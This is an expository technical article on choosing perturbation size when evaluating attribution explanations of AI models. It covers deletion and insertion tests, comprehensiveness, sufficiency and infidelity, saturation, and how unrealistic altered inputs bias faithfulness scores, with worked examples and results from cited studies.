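# How large a perturbation to use when testing explanations of AI models

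## What does a perturbation test ask of an explanation?

A perturbation test checks an explanation of an AI model by changing the model's input and recording what happens to the model's output, or to the explanation itself. A neural network that sorts photographs holds millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why a picture received a particular label. Researchers have built many methods that try to explain a trained model's outputs, but two methods can give conflicting explanations for the same picture's label. Usually there is no known correct explanation to compare them with, so testers experiment on the model instead.

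Most of these experiments concern attributions, which score each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) for its contribution to one output of the model. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives a typical example. Petsiuk and colleagues ran ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on a photograph of several sheep, and its predictions included a cow. To find which parts of the photograph led to that prediction, they covered it with random masks, recorded the probability of "cow" each time, and scored every pixel by the average probability over the masks that left it visible. The high-scoring pixels were mostly on a black sheep. They suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

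A viewer who finds the map convincing has checked only that it matches their own guess about what the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier identifies cars partly by the road beneath them. An accurate map would highlight the road, but a grader comparing it with a hand-drawn box around the car would mark it down. Covering the black sheep and measuring how the "cow" probability changes is a better check, because the evidence comes from the classifier.

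### Two families of test

Covering the sheep tests faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a given input. The tester alters the features with the highest scores and expects the output to change. If the "cow" probability does not change, the black sheep was probably not the reason for it, or the tester did not cover the sheep well enough, a possibility that causes a lot of trouble in practice.

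In a stability test, the tester changes the input slightly, without changing the model's decision, and expects the explanation to stay the same. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls this property robustness and says it matters in practice because people assume that an explanation for one input also holds for inputs that look similar. A loan applicant who learns that income was the deciding factor will not expect the explanation to change to postcode when the income figure is rounded.

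An unchanged model output counts against the explanation in a faithfulness test, but most stability tests require it. An explanation method can also be stable without being faithful. A method that returns the same map for every photograph is perfectly stable but provides no information about the model. A faithful attribution, meanwhile, may have to change quickly where the model's output changes quickly. Subhash and colleagues link part of an explanation's instability to the curvature of the model's function, though they add that some explanation methods fluctuate faster than the function itself.

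Both families contain many metrics. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,459 papers on evaluating explanations and sorted the 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one into 41 groups. Removing or restoring features in the order of their attribution scores accounts for 75 of these papers, more than any other group except comparison with a known ground truth. The main group of stability tests has 19 papers. Another 10 papers propose perturbing features without following the attribution's ranking and comparing the scores with the resulting changes in output, as the infidelity measure does.

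### Deletion, insertion and their relatives

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, gave the ordered removal test a general form. The tester divides the image into regions and sorts them by attribution score, so that $r_1$ is the most important and $r_2$ comes next. A function $g(x, r)$ destroys the information at region $r$ of image $x$. Most-relevant-first removal then produces a series of increasingly damaged images:

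$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big).$$

Least-relevant-first removal begins with the features that the attribution ranks lowest. If the attribution is good, the model's score for the original class should drop sharply at the start of most-relevant-first removal but stay high for a long time under least-relevant-first removal.

To turn the first curve into a number, Samek and colleagues use the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

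$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the model's score for the class, $L$ is the number of removal steps, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. For example, suppose an image has three regions and a starting score of 0.9. Removing the regions in the order given by one attribution lowers the score to 0.5, 0.2 and then 0.1, which gives an AOPC of (0 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8)/4, or 0.475. A second attribution's order gives scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and an AOPC of 0.30. If the replacement is the same each time, both runs end with the same fully damaged image, so the difference in AOPC comes entirely from the partly damaged images.

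The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues uses the same idea but reverses the scoring. They remove pixels in order of importance, plot the class probability against the fraction removed, and report the area under the curve, so a lower score is better. In their example, a picture of a goldfish, removing pixels in the order given by the RISE map lowered the "goldfish" probability faster than using the maps from two rival methods. The insertion test starts with an empty or heavily blurred canvas and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better.

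Inserting features from most to least relevant produces the same images, in reverse order, as deleting them from least to most relevant, and Dembinsky and colleagues treat the two tests as equivalent. They are equivalent only if both use the same filler, and Petsiuk and colleagues use different ones. For insertion, they start from a blurred canvas, because a sharp-edged patch on a plain background can resemble an unrelated object. A classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph "balloon", for example. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier fills in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

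*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a paper on a different attribution method, argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the original image and examines inputs near it, while insertion starts from a black image far away. This is right about the early steps, but a deletion run that continues to the end arrives at the same sort of blank image, and the late steps count towards the area under the curve as much as the early ones do.

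For text, the usual pair of measures comes from DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced them with the benchmark *ERASER* (2019). Their explanations are rationales: sets of words, without scores, that supposedly carry the prediction. (An attribution yields a rationale if the tester keeps its top-scoring words.) Write $s(x)$ for the probability of the predicted class, $x^{\setminus R}$ for the text without the rationale $R$, and $x^{R}$ for the rationale alone. Then

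$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s\big(x^{\setminus R}\big), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s\big(x^{R}\big).$$

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because deleting it should lower the probability of the model's prediction, and low sufficiency (despite the name), because the rationale alone should preserve the prediction. Suppose a model rates a 100-word film review positive with probability 0.92, and the rationale is 10 of those words. The probability drops to 0.35 without the rationale and is 0.88 with only the rationale, so comprehensiveness is 0.57 and sufficiency is 0.04, both respectable scores. But the first measurement deleted 10% of the review, while the second deleted 90%, and the sufficiency test deletes even more when the rationale is shorter.

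The measures can also contradict each other. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to ambiguity in the explanations rather than to measurement error. A bare list of words leaves open whether the prediction depends on those words or whether the words are enough to support it, and each measure tests a different reading. Choosing a perturbation size does not resolve which reading matters, so the tester has to decide that separately.

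### What makes a perturbation large

Perturbation magnitude depends on three choices. Amplitude is how far each altered feature moves from its original value, the removal fraction is the share of features replaced or deleted, and the replacement rule determines what goes in their place. Each is rarely informative without the other two. For example, setting a pixel to black changes a white pixel by the full range of the scale but leaves a black pixel unchanged, so blacking out half of a dark photograph may change the image very little.

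Published practice varies widely on all three. Dembinsky and colleagues found tests that remove single features, cells of a fixed grid, irregular image segments, windows of a time series, and internal activations that correspond to parts of an object. Some tests remove a preset amount at once, and others proceed step by step. As replacements, their review lists zeros, averages, Gaussian or uniform noise, blur, interpolation, shuffled regions, and values drawn from the whole dataset, a near neighbour or an example of the opposite class. Tests of language models swap in synonyms or add noise to the numerical representations of words. Some tests make larger changes where the attribution score is higher. The review describes perturbations as small changes to the input, but some of the procedures it lists erase nearly all of the input.

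These choices affect the test's results. Samek and colleagues compared four replacement rules on scene photographs, using attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Blurring the important regions left the model's score fairly flat, and filling each pixel with the average colour for its position did not lower the score abruptly either. Random colours worked much better, whether drawn from a uniform distribution or from one that matched the statistics of real images. The comparison used the gap between the model's score curves when regions were replaced least relevant first and most relevant first. This gap is a sensible proxy because a good rule should lower the score when it replaces important regions and have little effect elsewhere, but it doesn't directly measure how realistic the altered images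 are.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show that changing the replacement rule can change how attribution methods rank. They scored three methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a deletion-type measure on which lower is better. With uniform noise as the replacement, LRP came last at 25.19, behind Kernel SHAP at 23.94 and Saliency at 20.23. With blur, LRP came first at 19.31, ahead of Saliency at 22.96 and Kernel SHAP at 24.87. Both rules are in common use, so a paper that reported only one of these results would have looked normal.

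### A small change and a realistic one

The distance between the original input and the altered one is the obvious measure of a perturbation's size, but it doesn't show whether the altered input could have appeared in the model's training data.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and nearly every way of filling them in produces static. Photographs occupy a tiny region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold. It is pictured as a thin curved surface inside a much larger space. From any one photograph, a few directions lead to other plausible photographs, in which the light changes or an animal turns its head, but the vast majority lead to static. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the model was trained on. For a model trained on photographs, such inputs usually lie off the manifold.

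The two distances can differ widely. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1. If each of $n$ values changes by a typical amount $a$, the Euclidean length of the change is $a\sqrt{n}$. For a picture with 150,528 values, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 per value therefore has a length of about $0.15 \times 388 \approx 58$. Brightening the whole picture by 0.15 has about the same length, ignoring values that hit the top of the scale. The noise makes the picture very grainy, while the brightened picture looks like the same scene with a longer exposure.

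| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | Share of values changed | Euclidean length | Plausible as a photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 0.15 per value | all | about 58 | no |
| Brightness raised by 0.15 | all | about 58 | yes |
| Adversarial change, up to 8/255 per value | up to all | at most about 12 | looks normal, but has a pattern no camera would produce |
| Mid-grey regions set to black | 15.7% | about 77 | no |
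| Mid-grey regions set to uniform noise | 15.7% | about 44 | no |

(The 15.7% is the share of each image that Samek and colleagues replaced in their main experiments, in a hundred squares of 9 by 9 pixels.)

Noise leaves the manifold so reliably because it spreads its length evenly over all 150,528 directions. If a photograph could vary plausibly in 100 independent directions, a number chosen only for illustration, only about 1.5 of the noise's 58 units would lie along the manifold. The brightness shift puts its whole length into one plausible direction.

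The adversarial row shows the opposite case, a change that is small but atypical. An adversarial change is computed, usually from the model's gradients, to alter the output. Samek and colleagues cite earlier work in which a minor perturbation of a whole image flips its label. With a limit of 8/255 per value, the change can be at most about 12 units long, roughly a fifth of the length of the brightness shift, and a person would struggle to see it. It is atypical because it aligns with the model in a way that ordinary sensor noise essentially never will. If the model's score were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights of equal size, a change that matched the sign of every weight would move the score about 388 times as far as a typical change of the same length with random signs.

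Measuring an altered image's distance from the manifold is harder than measuring its distance from the original, because nobody has an exact description of the manifold. A common substitute is nearest-neighbour distance in a model's feature space. The tester runs many training images through a network and saves each image's activations at a late layer (2,048 numbers for ResNet50). The tester then runs the altered image through the same network and measures how far its activations are from the closest saved set, or from the tenth closest to reduce the influence of a single odd picture. If this distance is greater than it is for 95% of held-out real photographs, it is reasonable to call the altered image out-of-distribution. Raw pixel distance would work badly here, since two pictures of the same sheep shifted by a few pixels can differ at almost every point. The method's weakness is that it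 depends on the network that supplies the features. Training causes a network to discard information that does not help with its task, so a bizarre input can land next to a normal one, and an adversarial input may be designed to do so.

Realism to a human viewer is not quite the right standard either, because a real photograph may still be out of distribution for the model. Samek and colleagues tested a classifier trained on the MIT Places dataset on scene photographs from MIT Places and from another dataset, SUN397. Gradient-based attributions did worse than a random ordering of regions on SUN397 but better on MIT Places, at least for the first steps. Their explanation is that the SUN397 photographs lie off the manifold of the training images, where the classifier's local behaviour is poorly trained. They did not test this separately, but it is plausible. If it is correct, a tester can have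 an out-of-distribution problem before perturbing anything.

A faithfulness test needs a perturbation strong enough to destroy the information in a feature. The reliable ways of doing this produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall as much because the input is unusual as because the feature is gone. A realistic perturbation avoids this problem, but it can leave so much of the feature intact that the output barely changes, and good and bad attributions then receive nearly the same score.

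## What do small and large perturbations each measure?

The size of a perturbation would matter even if every perturbed input were realistic. Small and large perturbations measure different properties of a model, and an attribution can be right about one property but wrong about the other. A very small perturbation measures the local slope, which is how fast the output changes as a feature starts to change. A large perturbation measures a finite difference, which is the gap between the model's outputs at two separate inputs.

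### Slopes, jumps and flat regions

If a model $f$ has a single input feature $x$, lowering the feature by $d$ lowers the output by $f(x) - f(x-d)$. Dividing that drop by $d$ gives the average slope over the step, which approaches the derivative of $f$ at $x$ as $d$ shrinks towards zero. For a model with many features, the derivatives with respect to each feature form the gradient, which the attribution method Saliency uses as its scores.

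If the model is a straight line, the average slope is the same for every perturbation size $d$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a tiny network whose average slope depends on $d$. Its output is $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, because a small change in either direction leaves the output at 1. But lowering $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, an average slope of 0.5.

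Sundararajan and colleagues count the zero as a failure of the gradient. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (a reference input, such as a black image) to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives the feature a score of 1, the whole change in output. This score is the better answer to what happens without the feature, but the gradient at the input, which is zero, is the correct answer to what a small change would do.

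Lenders face a version of this choice when they tell rejected loan applicants the main reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for doing this, proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo. It replaces an applicant's details with those of an approved reference profile and identifies the factors that account for most of the difference in score, which is a finite difference. If an applicant's income is so low that a small rise would not affect the score, the gradient for income could be zero, even if income is the main gap between them and an approved borrower.

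Researchers call this flattening of the output around the input "saturation" (*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, 2020). Some of it comes from the way classifiers report probabilities. On the usual S-shaped curve that turns a raw score into a probability $p$, the slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. Saturation also occurs deeper inside networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports a test of Inception, an image classifier, on 30 photographs whose pixel values were scaled down towards black. In Inception's deepest layer, the cosine distance from the activations for the full-strength image was below 0.01 whenever the scaling factor was above 0.6. A tester who dimmed one of these photographs by a third would therefore have learned very little about what that layer responds to.

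A large step does not always escape a flat region, although Sundararajan and colleagues describe escaping flat regions as the idea behind methods that use large steps. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the example of a unit that outputs zero whenever its weighted total is negative. At the chosen input the total is −2, so both the output and the gradient are zero. Integrated gradients can also return zero if the whole line from the baseline lies on the flat side. A perturbation changes the output only if it raises the total above zero, which depends on its direction as well as its length.

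How far from the input does the gradient remain a useful guide? *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that it depends on what else is known about the model. If the model could be a polynomial of any degree, its gradient at one point reveals nothing about its outputs at a finite set of other points, since some polynomial fits both the gradient and any pattern of binary labels there. A limit on curvature changes this. Suppose the gradient cannot change faster than a rate $\beta$, and the slope in some direction is $m$. Moving a distance $\lambda$ in that direction then raises the output by at least

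$$m\lambda - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lambda^2,$$

which is positive as long as $\lambda < 2m/\beta$. With a slope of 0.5 and $\beta = 10$, the gradient guarantees a rise only for steps shorter than 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the guarantee extends to steps of 1. The function $\min(x,1)$ has a sharp corner, so no finite $\beta$ applies to it, and the same is true of most networks built from units with such corners.

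### How infidelity depends on the perturbation

Infidelity, the measure that Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, scores an attribution by how well it predicts changes in output:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The tester chooses a distribution $\mu$, draws perturbations $I$ from it, and subtracts each one from the input $x$. The product $I^\top\phi$ is the drop in output that the attribution $\phi$ implies, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared gap between them, so lower is better.

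The results below are for $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, with $x$ lowered by a fixed amount $d$. The two attributions are the gradient, which is 0, and the average slope between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, which is 0.5.

| $d$ | Actual drop | Drop implied by gradient | Squared error | Drop implied by average slope | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
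| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient is perfect for the two smaller changes and the average slope is perfect for the largest. Between $d = 1$ and $d = 2$ the actual drop is $d - 1$, so the two errors are equal when

$$(d-1)^2 = \Big(\frac{d}{2} - (d-1)\Big)^2 = \Big(1 - \frac{d}{2}\Big)^2,$$

which gives $d = 4/3$. Below this value the gradient scores better, and above it the average slope does. At $d = 4/3$ the model's true average slope over the step is 0.25, exactly halfway between the two attributions.

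The squared error at each step equals $d^2$ times the squared gap between the attribution and the true average slope, so very small perturbations give tiny errors to good and bad attributions alike. At $d = 0.01$, the average-slope attribution has a squared error of only 0.000025, even though it is off by 0.5, the same gap as at $d = 1$. Infidelity scores at different magnitudes are comparable only after each is divided by its $d^2$.

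When a distribution mixes sizes, the large ones dominate. If $d$ is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2, the gradient's infidelity is 0.333 and the average slope's is 0.104, even though the gradient is better at two of the three sizes. Yeh and colleagues derive the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity for any distribution. For a single feature, their formula reduces to

$$\phi^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[d\,(f(x) - f(x-d))\big]}{\mathbb{E}[d^2]}.$$

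Here $\phi^*$ is 2/5.25, or about 0.38, which is neither the slope at $x = 2$ nor the average slope over any of the three steps.

Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar attribution methods are optimal for particular perturbations:

| Perturbation | What scores best |
|---|---|
| One feature moved by an amount that shrinks to zero | The gradient |
| One feature set to zero | Occlusion, which scores a feature by the drop when it is removed |
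| The whole input moved to a fixed baseline | Any attribution whose contributions add up to the total change in output, including integrated gradients |
| Random subsets of features removed, with a particular weighting | Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding the features |

Reading the table requires distinguishing slopes from contributions. The infidelity formula takes slopes, while occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values give contributions, which are slopes multiplied by the distance moved. In the one-feature example, integrated gradients gives a contribution of 1. A tester who put that 1 into the formula as a slope would predict a drop of 2 at $d = 2$ and get a squared error of 1, the same as the gradient's. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds separately.

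With more than one feature, the removal fraction matters as well. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero for both features. Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation gives each feature a half. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. A perturbation test would settle it, but differently for different perturbations:

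- Setting both features to zero lowers the output by 1, and both attributions predict that exactly.
- Lowering either feature slightly favours integrated gradients, because only $x_1$ has any effect.
- Setting one feature to zero at a time lowers the output by 1 in either case. The squared errors of integrated gradients are 0 and 1, and the Shapley errors are 0.25 and 0.25, so Shapley wins.

The experiments of Yeh and colleagues follow the same pattern. On MNIST, when the perturbation moved the image to a noisy baseline, an attribution optimised for that perturbation had an infidelity of 0.51, compared with 2.75 for integrated gradients and 4.12 for the gradient. When they removed square patches instead, the attribution optimised for square patches had the lowest infidelity, 0.46, followed by SHAP (an approximation to Shapley values) at 1.20. With the perturbations from the Shapley row of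 the table, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. A low score therefore partly reflects a match between the perturbation the attribution is based on and the one used in the test.

Sharing a perturbation can still be useful when it fits the question. Yeh and colleagues made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model that relied on the picture and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to infer from an attribution which half a model used. They were right 88% of the time with an attribution optimised for removing a whole half, and between 47% and 53% of the time, about chance, with the three alternatives. The study had only 32 judgements per method, and the testers knew in advance where the caption was, which someone examining an unfamiliar model would not.

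No attribution can do well on every perturbation unless the model is very simple. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a general version of this for explanations that approximate a model with a simpler one, such as a linear function. Let $D$ be the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of the chosen type could achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is over one neighbourhood of perturbations, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least $D$. The proof constructs this second neighbourhood by sampling perturbations along the straight line towards the input where the explanation does worst. That line may run through inputs nobody cares about, so an explanation can still be useful despite the theorem. The theorem does support the advice in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), which lists the perturbation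 distribution among five choices that a study should report alongside its attributions.

If the model and the explanation are both linear, $D$ is zero and the theorem implies nothing, but perturbation tests can still disagree.

### Zeroing and noise on a linear model

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ has an output of 8 at the input (1, 5). Its slopes are 3 and 1 everywhere, so the gradient is exact for a change of any size. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second feature ranks first. Adding random noise with a mean of 0.5 to one feature at a time changes the output by an average of 1.5 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

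Zeroing moves the two features by different amounts, 1 and 5, so it measures each feature's contribution, its weight times its value. The noise moves both by the same average amount, so it measures only the slope, which is the weight. The two measures differ here even though the model has no curvature.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, state two propositions about linear models that generalise the example. When the replacement is zero, the attributions with the best deletion scores are integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input. When the test adds noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best are said to be Saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The zero result is correct. The noise result has a sign problem, which the example makes visible. Picard and colleagues add up the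 model's output after each removal step, and the lower total wins:

| Feature altered first | Set to zero | Noise of mean 0.5 added | Noise of mean 0.5 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (weight 3) | 5 + 0 = 5 | 9.5 + 10 = 19.5 | 6.5 + 6 = 12.5 |
| Second (weight 1) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 8.5 + 10 = 18.5 | 7.5 + 6 = 13.5 |

Their proof puts the largest weight first, which would be right if each alteration lowered the output in proportion to the weight. But adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so this order gives the worst total. The proposition holds if the noise is subtracted instead, or if all the weights are positive and the score measures the size of the change rather than the output itself. With either fix, zeroing and noise still favour different attributions, even on a linear model. Picard and colleagues also find that rankings on real image classifiers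 depend on the replacement. If the noise had a mean of zero, the average output of a linear model would not change, so this score could not separate any two orderings.

Both propositions rank features by signed values. Suppose the weights are 3 and −4 and the test subtracts noise from the features. The feature with weight −4 should be altered last, because altering it raises the output. Many heatmaps show absolute values, however, and a tester who ranked features by those would alter it first.

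### Taking the direction of the change into account

Deletion tests of slope attributions have a related problem with signs. Suppose a feature has a weight of 3 and a value one unit below average, and the test replaces that value with the average. The feature rises by 1 and the output by 3, as the gradient implies. But an ordinary deletion test gives an attribution a better score when removing an important feature lowers the output, so this rise worsens the gradient's score.

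*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this. The method still replaces features in order of attribution, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and computes a weighted area between the two curves. But a step now counts in the attribution's favour if the output moves in the direction implied by the sign of the attribution and the direction in which the feature moved.

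The paper tests the measure on credit records with 20 features and on photographs of skin lesions, using a linear model and a neural network for each. It reports 4,744 distinct explanations, but it counts each setting of an explanation method as one explanation, rather than each explained input. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, accounts for 4,530 of them.

On the linear models, the ordinary test rated the gradient about the same as random scores, although the gradient describes a linear model exactly. The directed test rated it well above the other methods. The pattern reversed for attributions that give contributions relative to a baseline. One of these, DeepLiftSHAP, often did worse than random scores on the linear credit model. The directed test therefore tests a different claim, and Iselborn and colleagues suggest reporting it alongside the ordinary one, since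 both use the same model outputs. Its effect was weaker on the photographs, where each step replaces many pixels at once. The method sums the pixels' movements before taking a sign, so opposite movements can cancel.

The directed test also takes less computation than infidelity. It needed 40 model evaluations per image, while infidelity needed 640 random perturbations before its estimates were steady enough to use. On the neural network for skin lesions, the median speed-up was 9.9 times and the mean was 8.3 times.

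Iselborn and colleagues compared the two measures' rankings. Higher scores are better on the directed test, but lower scores are better on infidelity, so agreement appears as a negative correlation.

| Model | Correlation, methods other than LIME | Correlation, LIME settings only |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| Credit, neural network | −0.42 | +0.70 |
| Skin lesions, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
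| Skin lesions, neural network | −0.42 | −0.64 |

For LIME on the credit network, the measures largely contradict each other. Iselborn and colleagues suspect that the infidelity scores are bunched too closely together and distorted by a few outliers, and they take this as evidence for their own measure. Perturbation size could also be a cause. Their infidelity test adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the directed test replaces each feature with its average, which typically moves it several times as far. On a curved model, this difference could make the two tests disagree, for the same reason that the ranking reversed at $d = 4/3$. It could also matter for the near-zero correlation on the linear skin-lesion model, because both tests score the predicted probability, which follows an S-shaped curve even when the raw score is linear. Iselborn and colleagues propose running the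 directed test with smaller, local changes in future work, which would help show how much of the disagreement comes from perturbation size.

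## Why are unrealistic inputs a problem for a faithfulness test?

Training fits a network's outputs to the training data and does little to determine its outputs for inputs far from that data. A tester who blacks out a third of a photograph, or deletes half the words of a review, relies on the outputs that training does little to determine. This problem doesn't arise when the model is a simple formula such as $\min(x, 1)$, whose output is equally meaningful at every input.

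The case against unrealistic inputs has three steps:

1. The tester replaces a feature and treats the change in output as the effect of losing that feature's information.
2. If the replacement makes the input unlike the training data, the strangeness of the input can also change the output.
3. The test records only the total change, so it does not identify the cause.

Most of the weight rests on the claim that strangeness changes the output, and for comparing attributions the claim has to be stronger than it looks. Write the drop in output as $D = I + S$, where $I$ is the part due to lost information and $S$ the part due to strangeness. For two attributions A and B,

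$$D_A - D_B = (I_A - I_B) + (S_A - S_B).$$

Suppose covering the black sheep lowers the "cow" probability by 0.40, and covering an equal area of grass lowers it by 0.35. Most of the 0.40 drop then has little to do with the sheep. But if the patch's strangeness lowers the probability by 0.35 wherever the patch goes, that effect cancels when the two drops are compared, and the sheep still correctly ranks above the grass. The objection to the ranking fails whenever $S$ is negligible or the same for both attributions.

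The effect of unrealistic inputs often differs between attributions. One attribution may select a compact block of pixels and another may select thousands of scattered ones, and black speckle makes an image strange in a different way from a black square. Probabilities also can't fall below zero, so once the image's strangeness alone has pushed the probability close to zero, losing important information can't lower it much further.

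### What a model's response to a strange input depends on

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument too weak for a single trained model. They point out that replacing some of the features undoubtedly caused the drop. $I$ is the drop that would occur if the altered input were ordinary to the model. But the altered input would be ordinary only to a model trained on different data, which would be a different model.

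Hase and colleagues argue that someone who reads that a word was important expects to learn how the model has learned to use that word as evidence. They call an explanation that conveys some other kind of information "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from earlier work. Nobody expects an importance score to depend on the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, or on the model's prior, the tendencies that come from its design and settings rather than from data. Both have some influence on the model's output for ordinary inputs, but they can have much more on unfamiliar inputs, because there is no training data to constrain the output.

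Hase and colleagues illustrate this with BERT, a language model, trained to judge the sentiment of single words. The tester removes a word by replacing it with a special mask token, so every altered input is the same lone mask. Suppose (with invented numbers) that two training runs both rate "excellent" 0.95 positive, but one rates the mask 0.50 and the other 0.90. The word's importance, measured by the drop in rating, is 0.45 in one run and 0.05 in the other, although both models rate the word identically. The mask is not wholly new to BERT, since its general training consists largely of guessing masked words, but BERT never learned from the sentiment data which label a mask should get.

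The paper's most direct evidence comes from comparing replacement rules. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two tasks: SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Every rule removed the same share of the text, so a difference in accuracy should come mainly from the rule. On SST-2, replacing tokens with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with the mask. For RoBERTa, deleting tokens from the review lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them from the network's attention layers.

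In this comparison, averaging predictions over plausible words from a language model was often more than 10 points less accurate than the best rule, even though it should give the most natural text. The comparison was unfair because the other rules used a majority vote over ten random deletions per text, while this one was so slow that it used only one. Plausible words can also reverse a review's meaning, so accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange the text is.

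Hase and colleagues then trained new models to be familiar with altered inputs, using each text plus a copy that had the same label but kept only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on unaltered text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raised accuracy on altered text by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the explanation scores. The table gives some of these scores in percentage points, including those for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages.

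| Test | Explanation method | Standard models | Models also trained on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, sufficiency (lower is better) | LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| | Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| | Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| BoolQ, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | LIME | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| | Random search | 55.78 | 31.62 |

Random search tries about a thousand random sets of words and keeps the best. On the standard SNLI models, it found partial texts that left the model slightly more confident, on average, than the complete text did. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs make it easier to find a set of words that sends the confidence to 0 or 1, and therefore easier to optimise these measures. The ranking of the methods also changes, as Anchors, which looks for words that almost always preserve the prediction, scores better than LIME on the standard SNLI models but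 worse on the other models.

The two columns describe different models, however, which limits what we can conclude from comparing them. Training on shortened texts with their original labels teaches a model to keep its prediction when words disappear, which would lower comprehensiveness even if strangeness had no effect. Explanations may plausibly vary more between seeds when the inputs are strange, but the study did not measure this. The claim rests on reasoning and on the general sensitivity of networks to their seeds.

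### Black patches and crossword puzzles

With images, the kind of mistake a model makes can help show whether it failed because it lost information or because the input was unrealistic. A classifier that has only lost information should become less certain, or guess something related to what remains. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches in photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Shown a partly blacked-out flatworm, ResNet-50 instead predicted a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of the patches. It got the class wrong whether the missing patches were the most salient, the least salient or random.

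The same thing happened across the 10,000 test images. With half of each image black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter black, its new predictions were largely irrelevant to the picture. Scattered black squares look a bit like a crossword, so the patches added evidence as well as removing it. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. Filling the patches with the average colour or random colours gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias, but it left enough information for a person to roughly identify a completely blurred picture. The bias was weaker for very large patches.

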